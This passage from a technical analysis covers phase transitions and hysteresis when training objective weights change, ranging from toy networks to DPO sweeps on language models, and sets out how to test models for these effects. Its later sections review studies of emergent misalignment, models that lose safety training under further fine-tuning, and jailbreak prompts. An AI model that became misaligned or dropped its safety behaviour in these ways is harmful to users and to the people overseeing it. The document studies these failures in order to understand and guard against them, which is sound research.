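In the fold model with c = 1, the old policy came back once the weight had moved far enough. In the three-layer chain it never does, because the slope close to s = 0 is about 6λs, and gradient descent without noise therefore pushes s back towards zero for every λ above 0. The valley around zero does become very shallow when λ is small, with a hilltop near s = λ that is only about λ³ high, or 0.001 at λ = 0.1.

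Setting weight decay to zero removes this valley, but recovery is still slow. If s has shrunk to 0.001 and each step moves it by 0.01 times the slope, the three-layer chain takes about 17,000 steps to reach s = 0.5, compared with about 160 for the two-layer chain.

### Why depth decides the type of transition

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that the same pattern holds for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, of any width with a single output. Without a hidden layer, there is no transition. With one hidden layer, there is a second-order transition where λ equals the strength of the correlation between input and target (1 in the chain). With two or more, there is a first-order transition, for which Ziyin and Ueda had no formula.

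They also proved that the lowest attainable loss can't jump in a network of finite depth, even a non-linear one. This loss corresponds to the best weighted sum, which is continuous even where the best policy jumps.

As in the fold model, the loss a developer sees in training can still jump. At the fold point, the working chain has a loss of 1.125, half of it error and half penalty. When the chain collapses to zero, the loss drops to 1, so a developer who watched only the total would see an improvement just as the network stopped working.

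Ziyin and Ueda confirmed the two types of transition in networks with tanh activations, which bend each layer's output into an S-shaped curve. For the networks with two hidden layers, they trained from three starting scales at each λ and kept the lowest loss, which is a sensible way to estimate the best solution but hides any hysteresis. In a separate experiment with two hidden layers, networks with larger random starting parameters and networks with smaller ones ended at different losses over a wide range of λ, because one group was stuck.

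As a remedy, they suggest penalising a higher power of the parameters' size, which for three layers is the fourth power. In the chain, a penalty proportional to s⁴ is smaller than the 2s³ reduction in error when s is small, so zero is no longer a local minimum and the output changes continuously with λ. In their experiments the useless solution disappeared even at high λ, although networks near zero still took a long time to move away. Whether the output jumps therefore depends on how the developer measures size as well as on the network.

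### Losing features one after another

Real data contain many patterns, and a network may keep some while losing others. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends the theory to linear networks with several inputs and outputs. A feature is a pattern in the inputs that predicts a pattern in the outputs, and its strength η measures how closely the two vary together. If the input patterns are uncorrelated with one another, the total loss splits into separate chains, one for each feature.

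For inputs of equal variance 1, both critical values of λ in the three-layer chain are multiplied by η^(4/3). Ladewig and colleagues use strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 as their example, which gives:

| Strength η | Best network drops the feature at λ = | Network followed upwards loses it at λ = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 |

As the penalty weight λ rises, the network loses its weakest feature first, and each feature has its own range of λ in which two outcomes are stable. A single measure of accuracy would fall in steps.

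The formulas also cover deeper networks. For ten layers and η = 1, the best output jumps at λ = 0.10, but a network tracked as λ increases does not jump until 0.29. The best output just before the jump is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for three layers. So greater depth makes the jump larger and widens the range of λ with two stable outcomes.

These calculations assume unlimited training data. With limited data, the measured correlations vary from sample to sample, and so do the transition points. Averaging over many samples makes the transition look gradual, so an experimenter looking for jumps should plot individual runs as well as their average.

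### Experiments with a rising penalty

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, tested non-linear networks with one or two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The networks were trained to predict one number from two others closely correlated with it. Ersoy and Wiesner raised λ in small steps, starting each network from the parameters of the previous one, and recorded each network's error and the distance of its parameters from zero.

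Both changed continuously in networks with one hidden layer but jumped at the same λ in networks with two. These experiments agree with the chain, although the abstract gives the two orders of transition the wrong way round. When the networks predicted two numbers, a second transition appeared at both depths. Replacing weight decay with a KL penalty on the network's internal representation produced similar transitions, so the transitions don't depend on penalising the parameters directly.

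Ersoy and Wiesner then trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. As λ rose, they found four transitions before the last one, where the network stopped distinguishing digits at all. A program that detects changes in a curve picked out these points, but it can also respond to a steep slope. The digit experiment is therefore weaker evidence of true jumps than the experiment with two inputs, where the parameters visibly skipped a range of values.

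Their appendix comes closer to a test for hysteresis. They trained a new network from random parameters at each λ instead of carrying parameters over from the previous value. With two hidden layers, the new networks failed at a lower λ than the carried-over ones. Near the transition, some new networks became accurate while others at the same λ stayed useless.

The chain produces both results. A new three-layer chain reaches the working valley only if its starting s is beyond the hilltop, which requires s − s⁴ to exceed λ. A chain that starts at s = 0.3 fails above λ = 0.292, and one that starts at s = 0.4 fails above λ = 0.374, so between these values the outcome depends on the start. A chain that already works keeps working as λ is raised, until λ reaches 0.472.

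This is good evidence that two outcomes can be stable at the same λ, which hysteresis requires. But it compares carried-over networks with new ones, and both comparisons used rising values of λ or independent runs. Some of the gap may also be lag, since Ersoy and Wiesner trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and a carried-over network might have collapsed at the same λ with more training. They also mention that narrower hidden layers made the two outcomes overlap, so it is unclear how much overlap remains in wide networks.

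In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) returned to the digits and trained three networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The networks had different parameters at λ = 0, and λ was then raised for each. The three curves of error against λ were indistinguishable. At each of the five main transitions, the networks lost the ability to recognise one or more particular digits.

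Raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the transitions. Ersoy and colleagues also point out that a network typically jumps at a higher λ than the one at which the two solutions have equal loss, as the delay rule predicts for a rising λ. The sweeps only increased λ, though, so they don't show where the lost digits would come back if λ were lowered.

### Lowering the penalty again

The closest experiment to a return test is in Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained three-layer linear networks on data with two features, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. Some networks started at a λ just high enough to remove the weaker feature, and others at a λ that removed both. They then lowered λ in a single step and continued training.

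New networks learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. Networks that had lost the weaker feature regained it abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. Those that had lost both needed more than 10,000. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the recovery to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In a further test, the wait grew roughly exponentially when they reduced the learning rate, as Kramers's formula predicts.

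The contrast between 10 epochs and thousands is striking, but it is unclear how far λ was lowered. The text gives 0.32 and a figure caption gives 0.03. The formulas of Ladewig and colleagues suggest that 0.03 is correct. Under those formulas, networks with and without the weaker feature have equal loss at λ = 0.295, so at 0.32 a network without the feature already has the lower loss and has no lower minimum to move to.

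A result from Wang and Jacot (2023) is also hard to reconcile with these escapes. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, they proved that stochastic gradient descent in such networks can jump from a solution with more features to one with fewer, but has zero probability of jumping back.

In the three-layer chain, noise can push s toward zero but cannot bring it back once s is small enough. Suppose the target varies between examples, from 0 to 2 with an average of 1. For an example with target t, the slope is 6s(λ − ts + s⁴). If λ = 0.1 and s is below 0.05, then ts is always less than λ, so every example makes s smaller and no sequence of examples can carry the network out. The fold model allowed escape because its noise was equally strong everywhere, whereas here the noise fades as s approaches zero. If the same holds in the networks of Ersoy and Wiesner, something other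 than batch noise must have freed them. Perhaps they had not completely lost the features when λ was lowered, but this is a guess.

None of these experiments clearly includes a full sweep of λ up and back down in the same steps. Ersoy and Wiesner describe the same sweep as rising in one appendix and falling in the next. Its jumps came at λ = 0.36 and 0.42, close to the fold points of 0.351 and 0.411 that the formulas give for a rising λ. If λ had been falling, the chain would have stayed at zero until λ was well below those values, so the sweep was probably upwards.

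*Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, an older study by Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, did find a loop, but it kept λ fixed and varied the amount of training data. For a single neuron with an S-shaped response, they calculated that two states would be stable over a range of data sizes, and simulations from different starting points confirmed this. Strong enough weight decay removed the transition, so a penalty can merge two valleys in some networks even though it can create them in others.

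### From small networks to large ones

The larger digit network had about 118,000 parameters, while language models have billions. Ersoy and colleagues expect similar transitions in other kinds of network, but they tested only feed-forward ones, which pass information once through a simple sequence of layers. They call it an open question how the pattern appears in transformers, the design used in today's language models.

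The strength of the penalty may matter more than the number of parameters. Ladewig and colleagues found that their theory described the digit networks fairly well at high λ, where a network has small parameters and behaves almost like a linear one. Below about λ = 0.02, the features no longer appeared in sudden steps and the linear description failed. Developers who want accurate networks usually keep the penalty weak, so the theory is least reliable at the settings they are most likely to use. Ziyin and Ueda say their theory may not apply to networks with ReLU activations, a common type with a sharp corner at zero.

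Weight decay is also an unusual objective because it always pulls the parameters towards zero, where the network is useless. Caution doesn't do this to a language model, so the prediction that the old behaviour never returns may not carry over. The reason for the jump could be more general. In the chain, weakening all three layers reduces the output much faster than it reduces the penalty, so a half-working network is a poor compromise. A skill that depends on several parts of a language model working together might create the same kind of dent in the trade-off curve, but an experimenter would have to test this.

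## Testing a language model for jumps and hysteresis

A developer can test whether a language model's behaviour jumps as the objective weights change, and whether the old behaviour returns when the change is reversed. This takes experiments because the model's loss depends on billions of parameters, so nobody can calculate its fold points. The developer usually starts by training a separate model at each setting of the weights, then trains a single model through the same settings in order and back again.

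### Training a separate model at each weight

The developer starts every run from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The data, number of steps, learning rate and reference policy also stay the same, so any difference between two runs comes from the weight or from chance.

Training software uses a random seed to set the order of the examples, and runs that differ only in their seed can settle in different valleys. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that when the fine-tuning of a language model is disturbed slightly, an earlier disturbance leads to a higher barrier between the disturbed and undisturbed models. The barrier is the rise in loss along a straight line between their parameters.

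The developer therefore needs several seeds at each weight. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.13 between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.08, so a difference below about 0.2 could easily be chance. Xu's experiments with altered rewards don't allow this comparison because they had only one model per condition.

The developer should measure behaviour as well as the training score, because the best training score is continuous even where the best policy jumps. But measures of behaviour can show an apparent jump where the model's raw scores change smoothly. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the raw score of "yes" rises steadily from 5 points below that of "no" to 5 points above it, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, and about three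 quarters of that rise happens while the difference is between −2 and 2. A test that records only the more likely answer switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" when the two scores are equal.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found such jumps when they trained five models to choose between near-synonyms such as "guilt" and "shame". Their score combined the models' probabilities with the similarity of the words' embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. The softmax step must have caused the jumps, because they still occurred when the embeddings were frozen, even though they looked like phase transitions in the embeddings. A developer should therefore record the log-odds of the answers as well as which answer the model chooses.

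Next, the developer adds objective weights to the grid where behaviour changes most, because only finer spacing can distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Plotting every run also helps, since an average over seeds can hide two distinct groups of models.

### Taking one model up and back down

For the return test, the developer keeps training the same model while changing the weight. For example, w could go from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 and back again, with 1,000 training steps at each weight. Suppose helpfulness at w = 0.5 is 2 on the way up and 8 on the way down. The difference could come from hysteresis or from extra training, because the model has had 3,000 steps of training at the first measurement and 7,000 at the second.

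Three controls help to find the cause:

- **Equal total steps.** The developer copies the model when it has finished its first 1,000 steps at w = 0.5 and trains the copy there for another 4,000.
- **A longer hold.** The developer repeats the sweep with, say, 4,000 steps at each weight, and extends the copy's training to match.
- **A restart.** The developer trains the original checkpoint at w = 0.5 for 7,000 steps.

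| Result at w = 0.5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copy also reaches 8 | Extra training |
| The copy stays at 2, and the gap closes with longer holds | Lag |
| The copy stays at 2, and the gap remains with longer holds | Hysteresis, at least for training of this length |

The restart shows which behaviour the original checkpoint learns at w = 0.5. If the restarted model reaches 2, the model that came down from w = 0.7 has kept a behaviour it would not have learned at this weight. If the restarted model reaches 8, the copy is stuck instead.

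The learning rate should be the same at every weight. If it falls during the sweep, the model may look stuck when it is only changing more slowly. The reference policy should also stay the same. If the developer replaces it with the latest model at each weight, the KL penalty pulls towards a different policy on the way down than on the way up, so the objective depends on history. Retraining on reversed preferences is a separate test, because it changes the data.

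*Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) includes a clean version of the return test, using networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. Ten networks trained with a loss weight of 10⁻⁸ throughout, while others started at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁶ and switched to 10⁻⁸ halfway through. All of them moved toward the same result, so there was no sign of hysteresis from either side. Language models may behave differently, but the same design would work for testing them.

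### Pollanen's sweep of three language models

Pollanen (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *The Viscosity of Logic*, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one response to the other. Its parameter β acts as the weight. Pollanen tried 13 values of β on three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Every run in the sweep started from the base model and lasted 200 steps, with four pairs per step.

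The tests covered logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and sycophancy. The score on a question is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score means that the model favours the right answer. Mistral had these average scores, with one run per value:

| β | Logic | Format | Preference margin in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 4.44 | 1.4 |
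| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | 3.1 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | −0.13 | 3.8 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | −0.52 | 5.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | −1.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | −0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | −1.09 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | −1.24 | 6.9 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | 8.3 |

Logic is positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this narrow band as a sharp transition and notes that, at its edge, the step-to-step fluctuation of the preference margin during training also fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009.

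The band could be noise on top of a smooth curve. The logic scores of five runs at β = 0.006 had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. The six logic scores from β = 0.008 to 0.020 all lie between −0.06 and 0.16, so they differ no more than scores from different seeds at a single β would. Pollanen reports that the variance is highest near 0.006, but it can't be small at 0.01 either, because five runs there in a later experiment averaged 0.29, higher than any score in the table. The figures would fit a logic score that rises to about zero, stays there over a range of β and then falls again.

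The logic score is also an average over only three questions. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored 2.38 and −0.62 on two syllogisms and −1.62 on a question about ordering, which average to nearly zero. Its score on the first syllogism was positive at every β, and its score on the ordering question was never positive. Its score on the other syllogism was positive only at β = 0.001, where the average was lowest. Mistral therefore favoured the right answer to just one of the three questions both inside the band and on either side of it.

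The largest change in the table, however, is a 5-point fall in the format score between β = 0.0005 and 0.001. Pollanen put the extra grid points between 0.006 and 0.015, so it's unclear whether this was a jump, a gradual decline or one unusual run. Testing more values and seeds in the lower interval would settle it.

The other two models showed no such band. Qwen's scores changed gradually as β rose, with some abilities improving while others worsened. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold in a check at three values of β. At β = 0.006, the variance of its logic score across seeds was 27 times smaller than Mistral's. In an extra logic test with shorter, faster training, Mistral's score rose by 175% between β = 0.009 and 0.010 while Qwen's varied smoothly, but each model had only one seed.

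In LLaMA-2, the preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score across the 13 values of β. Choosing the β with the highest margin would have given one of the models with the worst logic scores. β may affect both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that raising the margin damages logic. In Mistral the correlation was 0.27, so the risk of choosing β by margin depends on the model.

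The training loss is no better a guide. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained models with β = 0.01 and 0.02 and halved the learning rate for the larger β. Their validation losses were almost identical, but one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on an instruction-following test differed by 14 percentage points.

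### The return test and the missing control

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral by two routes that both ended at β = 0.01. One group of models trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at β = 0.01 for another 200. With five seeds per route, the average scores were:

| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
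| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

A rank test, which makes weaker assumptions, gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs, because five differences all point the same way by chance in 2 out of 32 cases. A sixth seed with a difference in the same direction would have lowered p to 0.031. The difference in logic is therefore probably real, but five seeds are too few to establish it firmly.

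The cause is much less certain, because the second route had 400 steps of training and the first had 200. Pollanen finds it striking that twice as much training gave worse scores, but more training can lower a score even if the weight never changes.

Lu and Jiang (2026) explain in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step changes the average score on an objective in proportion to the covariance between that score and the weighted sum, taken over the model's current responses. If responses with a high weighted sum also tend to be accurate, accuracy rises. But as training changes the mix of responses, the covariance can change sign.

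For example, suppose a model gives long wrong answers 80% of the time, long correct ones 10% and short wrong ones 10%. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6, so these answers earn 0, 0.4 and 0.6 points. At first, most wrong answers are long and earn less than correct ones, and the covariance between accuracy and the weighted sum is 0.03. Each unit of training multiplies the probability of an answer by e to the power of its points, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Accuracy rises from 10% to 21% after about 4.5 units. By then most wrong answers are short and earn more than correct ones, so accuracy falls to 12% after 10 units and 2% after 20. Accuracy rises and then falls even though the weights stay the same and there is no second valley.

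Lu and Jiang trained three small Qwen models to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared several ways of combining the rewards, starting from equal weights. With every established method, at least one model improved on some objectives and got worse on others, although Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three. They didn't sweep the weights, so their experiments neither support nor rule out a jump. The results do show that the outcome at one setting depends on both the model and the length of training.

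Pollanen's experiment lacks a control group trained at β = 0.01 for 400 steps. If that group's logic score also fell to about −0.12, extra training would explain the gap. If it stayed near 0.29, the time at β = 0.02 would be the likely cause, and holding β at 0.01 for longer could show whether the effect wears off. Another group could start at β = 0.005 and then move up to 0.01. Each of these 400-step runs uses only 1,600 pairs, so the whole set would take little compute.

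### Whether a larger β means more pressure

Pollanen treats a larger β as more pressure to follow the preferences and concludes that too much pressure did lasting damage. But in the derivation of DPO, β is the strength of a KL penalty (written τ in earlier sections), so a larger β should hold the model closer to its reference. Pollanen mentions that this effect may dominate above the narrow band.

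Both readings follow from the DPO loss. Let Δ be the log of how many times likelier the model makes the preferred response than the rejected one, minus the same figure for the reference policy. At the start of training, Δ is 0. For each pair, DPO minimises

ln(1 + exp(−βΔ)),

which pushes Δ up with a force of

β/(1 + exp(βΔ)).

| Δ | Force at β = 0.01 | Force at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |
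| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.0269 |
| 31 | 0.0042 | 0.0043 |
| 60 | 0.0035 | 0.0002 |

The gradient is initially ten times as large with the larger β, but it shrinks much sooner. With plain gradient descent, a model trained with the larger β can therefore be further from the reference than one trained with the smaller β after a short run, but closer to it after a long run.

Pollanen used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor such as β. Kruzhilov estimated that, at the start of training, AdamW lost half of this compensation at a β of about 0.00001 in one other model and 0.0000007 in another. Pollanen's smallest β was at least 45 times larger than either value. If the same holds for Mistral, the remaining effect of β is mainly the earlier fading, which supports the usual reading even in short training. The 200 steps at β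 = 0.02 would then have been the gentler part of the longer route, and extra training would be a more likely cause of the lower scores.

The preference margins give a rough check of how far Mistral moved from the reference. DPO software usually reports the margin as β times Δ. If Pollanen's figures follow this convention, Δ was about 2,800 at β = 0.0005 and only 83 at β = 0.1, so the larger β kept Mistral much closer to the reference. If the margins are plain values of Δ, Mistral ended up further from the reference at the larger β.

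The deciding control would be to measure each trained model's KL divergence from the reference. If Pollanen's reading is right, the divergence must be larger at β = 0.02 than at 0.01.

Kruzhilov's own sweep shows that changing β can make a model's KL divergence from the reference rise and then fall without any jump. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent, using five seeds for most settings. The model hardly moved at the smallest β. Its divergence reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

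Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training stalls when the force drops below some small value h. Setting the force equal to h gives

Δ = (1/β) × ln(β/h − 1).

The model doesn't move if β is below 2h, and it moves furthest at about 4.6h. From Kruzhilov's data, h appears to be about 0.0006. The formula then gives a Δ of 0 at β = 0.0012, about 205 at 0.0014, a peak of 464 near 0.0028 and 275 at 0.01. Δ rises continuously but very steeply just above β = 0.0012, so someone who tried only β = 0.001 and 0.002 could easily mistake the rise for a jump.

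A developer who varies the weight between two rewards can also hold the KL divergence constant. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a target of 0.1 at every weight. Differences between the models then show which way they moved, rather than how far. This control hides any jump in the KL divergence, so it works best alongside an ordinary sweep.

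### Gradual and abrupt results in other sweeps

Several other studies found gradual changes or almost none. For AI agents, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the results of all training set-ups fell along one line, with safety lower where helpfulness was higher (R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives together only produced another point on that line, even though the data included responses that did well on both. The set-ups didn't step through values of a single weight, so the study could have missed a jump.

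Lu and colleagues did baseline runs with the weight on accuracy fixed at 0.5, 0.334 and 0.25. With one common training method, accuracy was 0.832, 0.832 and 0.837 respectively, while the average response shortened from 701 to 687 and then 650 tokens. Each figure is an average over the best checkpoints of a run, which would smooth out some variation.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), responses grew smoothly longer as the penalty on length fell, while performance improved and then levelled off. *TrueBrief* (2026) tried DPO for summarising documents, with five values of β from 0.2 to 0.6. The faithfulness of the summaries stayed between 0.634 and 0.651.

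Sweeps over the weights on two rewards tend to be coarse. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8, for several Qwen and Gemma models. The weights are 0.15 apart, so a jump between two neighboring weights would look the same as a steep slope.

Some penalties on length or harm seem to have abrupt effects. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward that a 1.5-billion-parameter model received for correct but long-winded answers to maths problems. With a reward of 0.5, the model solved 28.8% of AIME24, a set of competition problems, and 82.2% of the easier MATH-500. With a reward of 0, it solved 7.9% and 43.6%, respectively.

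When the reward for a long correct answer is zero, it earns the same as a wrong one, so the model has no reason to solve a problem that needs a long answer. Any positive reward gives the model a reason, so the best policy for such a problem jumps at exactly zero. But a reward of 0.3 only partly restored accuracy, which suggests that the trained model changed more gradually. With only four settings (the last was 0.7), it is hard to say more.

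*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) penalised a model for harmfulness above a set limit. When the strength of the penalty varied between 3 and 10 during training, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) became safe. With a fixed strength of 30, all responses were safe, but many became much less helpful. This isn't good evidence of a jump, because there were only two settings, the comparison relies on scatter plots, and one penalty varied during training while the other didn't.

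A change in the best policy also can't easily explain the loss of helpfulness. In the earlier example with 10 days of staff time, suppose the developer maximises helpfulness minus k times any shortfall in caution below 7. The best policy is (3, 7) for every k above 1, and raising k further makes no difference because there is no shortfall left to penalise. Pandit and colleagues' scores have a different scale, so the best policy could change at some k between 10 and 30. Even so, a penalty that applies only above the limit shouldn't make the best policy more cautious than the limit requires. Perhaps the strong penalty drove the model too far during training.

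Average accuracy can also hide jumps on individual problems. *PACE* (2026) derives a limit on how strongly developers can penalise length before a model gives up on a problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token loses α points, solving a problem that needs L tokens gives a positive score only while α is below 1/L. Above that, a very short wrong answer scores better. The best policy therefore switches to a short wrong answer at α = 0.002 on a problem that needs 500 tokens and at α = 0.0005 on one that needs 2,000. On a benchmark with many problems between these lengths, average accuracy would decline gradually as α rises, even though the best policy jumps on each problem. A developer who sees a smooth average should therefore plot the results for individual problems too.

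## Going back to an earlier training objective

Suppose a developer trains a model to be cautious, then trains it to be more helpful, and later wants the caution back. Retraining on the first objective may fail to restore it however long the training lasts, as in the fold model when the weight hasn't moved back far enough. It may restore the caution but leave the model internally different from one trained only on the first objective. Or it may restore the caution faster than the model first learned it.

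Only the first outcome is hysteresis in behaviour. The other two are forms of path dependence, which Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger defined in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. A test that only scores the final answers, like Pollanen's comparison of two routes to the same β, can't detect either. The developer can detect them by looking inside the model or training it further.

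### Undoing emergent misalignment

Training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on different mixtures of good and bad answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Broad misbehaviour appeared once 25% to 75% of the answers were bad, depending on the subject. They also took a version of GPT-4o that misbehaved after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. Its measured misalignment fell to zero after about 120 examples, or 30 training steps.

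This quick recovery doesn't rule out hysteresis, because the second round of training used only good data. The old policy can return in the fold model too when the weight goes all the way back. Hysteresis would show up at intermediate shares of bad answers. If a fresh model becomes misaligned when 50% of its training answers are bad, the developer could test for hysteresis by training an already misaligned model on a mixture with 40% bad answers and checking whether it recovers.

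The recovery may also be less complete than it looks. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained open models on bad advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. A few training steps on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour, but a few steps on bad advice then brought it back.

### Elasticity

Further training can undo safety training just as easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (*Language Models Resist Alignment*, 2024) attribute this to elasticity, a tendency of models to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when trained further. They first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones.

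The models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores worsened faster and ended up worse. The score curves of two such models must therefore cross at a point where both have the same score. If the score alone determined how a model responds to further training, the two models would change in the same way from then on. They don't, so the earlier training must have left some other difference between them.

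The initial drop was also faster in larger models across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and faster with more pretraining across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

It is less clear that deeper alignment always reverts faster. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models quickly returned to their starting level regardless of how long the first stage lasted. Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps, while Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples, and the two studies used mostly different models.

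In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected its answers at each point. They then trained later versions on earlier answers and earlier versions on later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1. This may be partly because an earlier version's answers are easier to predict.

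Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a program that compresses text. Its capacity is limited, so it fits large datasets better than small ones. They prove, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, that adding a little new data changes the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data improves. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more.

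However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together. It ignores the order of training, so it can explain why a small dataset loses influence but not why two models with different training histories behave differently.

### The direction of the return

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new training data are harmless. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) tested whether the model is then moving back towards an earlier state, in which it was already a helpful assistant but did not yet refuse harmful requests. They couldn't observe such a state directly, so they built stand-ins by briefly training the base model on helpful conversations without refusals.

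For each stand-in, the difference between its average internal activations and those of the safety-trained model on 128 harmful prompts gives a direction. Nine stand-ins, trained on three data sources, gave similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.86 (identical directions have a cosine of 1).

Poppi and Lukas then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general instructions, maths problems or structured data. In five runs for which they had specified the test in advance, movement along this direction made up 29.5% of the path between saved checkpoints. Movement along comparison directions, built from random variation between prompts, made up less than 6.8% of the path in 95% of cases.

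After 100 steps of training on general instructions, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 2.8% to 24.6%. When the training objective also penalised movement along the direction, the share rose only to 5.7%. Rewarding that movement instead raised it to 48.8%.

In a control experiment, blocking movement along five random directions reduced the unsafe share by 9.3 points on average, compared with 9.0 points for blocking the chosen direction in the same set of runs. The chosen direction predicts where the model will move, but much of the protection may come from restricting its movement, regardless of direction.

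It is also uncertain whether the model is returning to an earlier state. The stand-ins and the later models both trained on ordinary helpful data, which could move them in the same direction even if the model kept no trace of that state. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their comparison doesn't rule this out. In a smaller Llama model, the movement after 100 steps matched the direction of a helpful stand-in (cosine of about 0.77) better than that of the raw base model (about 0.56). The model therefore seems to become a less cautious assistant rather than return to its pretrained state.

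### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how quickly a model gains or loses a behaviour in supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Let S be the share of its answers that are safe. Let C₊ be the chance that two randomly chosen safe answers from the model are identical, and C₋ the same for unsafe answers. Finally, let D be the chance that an example from the training data matches a random safe answer from the model, minus the chance that it matches a random unsafe one. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect the others, a small step changes S in proportion to

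S(1 − S) × [D − S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋].

D is the driving force, which comes from the training data. The other two terms in the square brackets are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's own answers.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe, its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten wordings, and the new training data favour neither safe nor unsafe answers, so that D = 0. If the model always refuses in the same words, C₊ is 1 and the bracket is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it uses ten refusals equally often, C₊ is 0.1 and the bracket is −0.08. The model with a single refusal initially loses its safety about 11 times as fast.

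Experiments by Huang and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained models on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten refusals, ordinary safe answers, and safe answers rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster. Huang and colleagues had used Alpaca to prepare the models before the safety training, so the second stage was partly a return to earlier data.

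The base model doesn't appear in the formula, so if safe and unsafe answers are equally varied, the rebound force is zero at S = 0.5, whatever the model did before. The formula explains why extreme behaviour is easy to reverse, but explaining a pull towards pretraining requires a further assumption.

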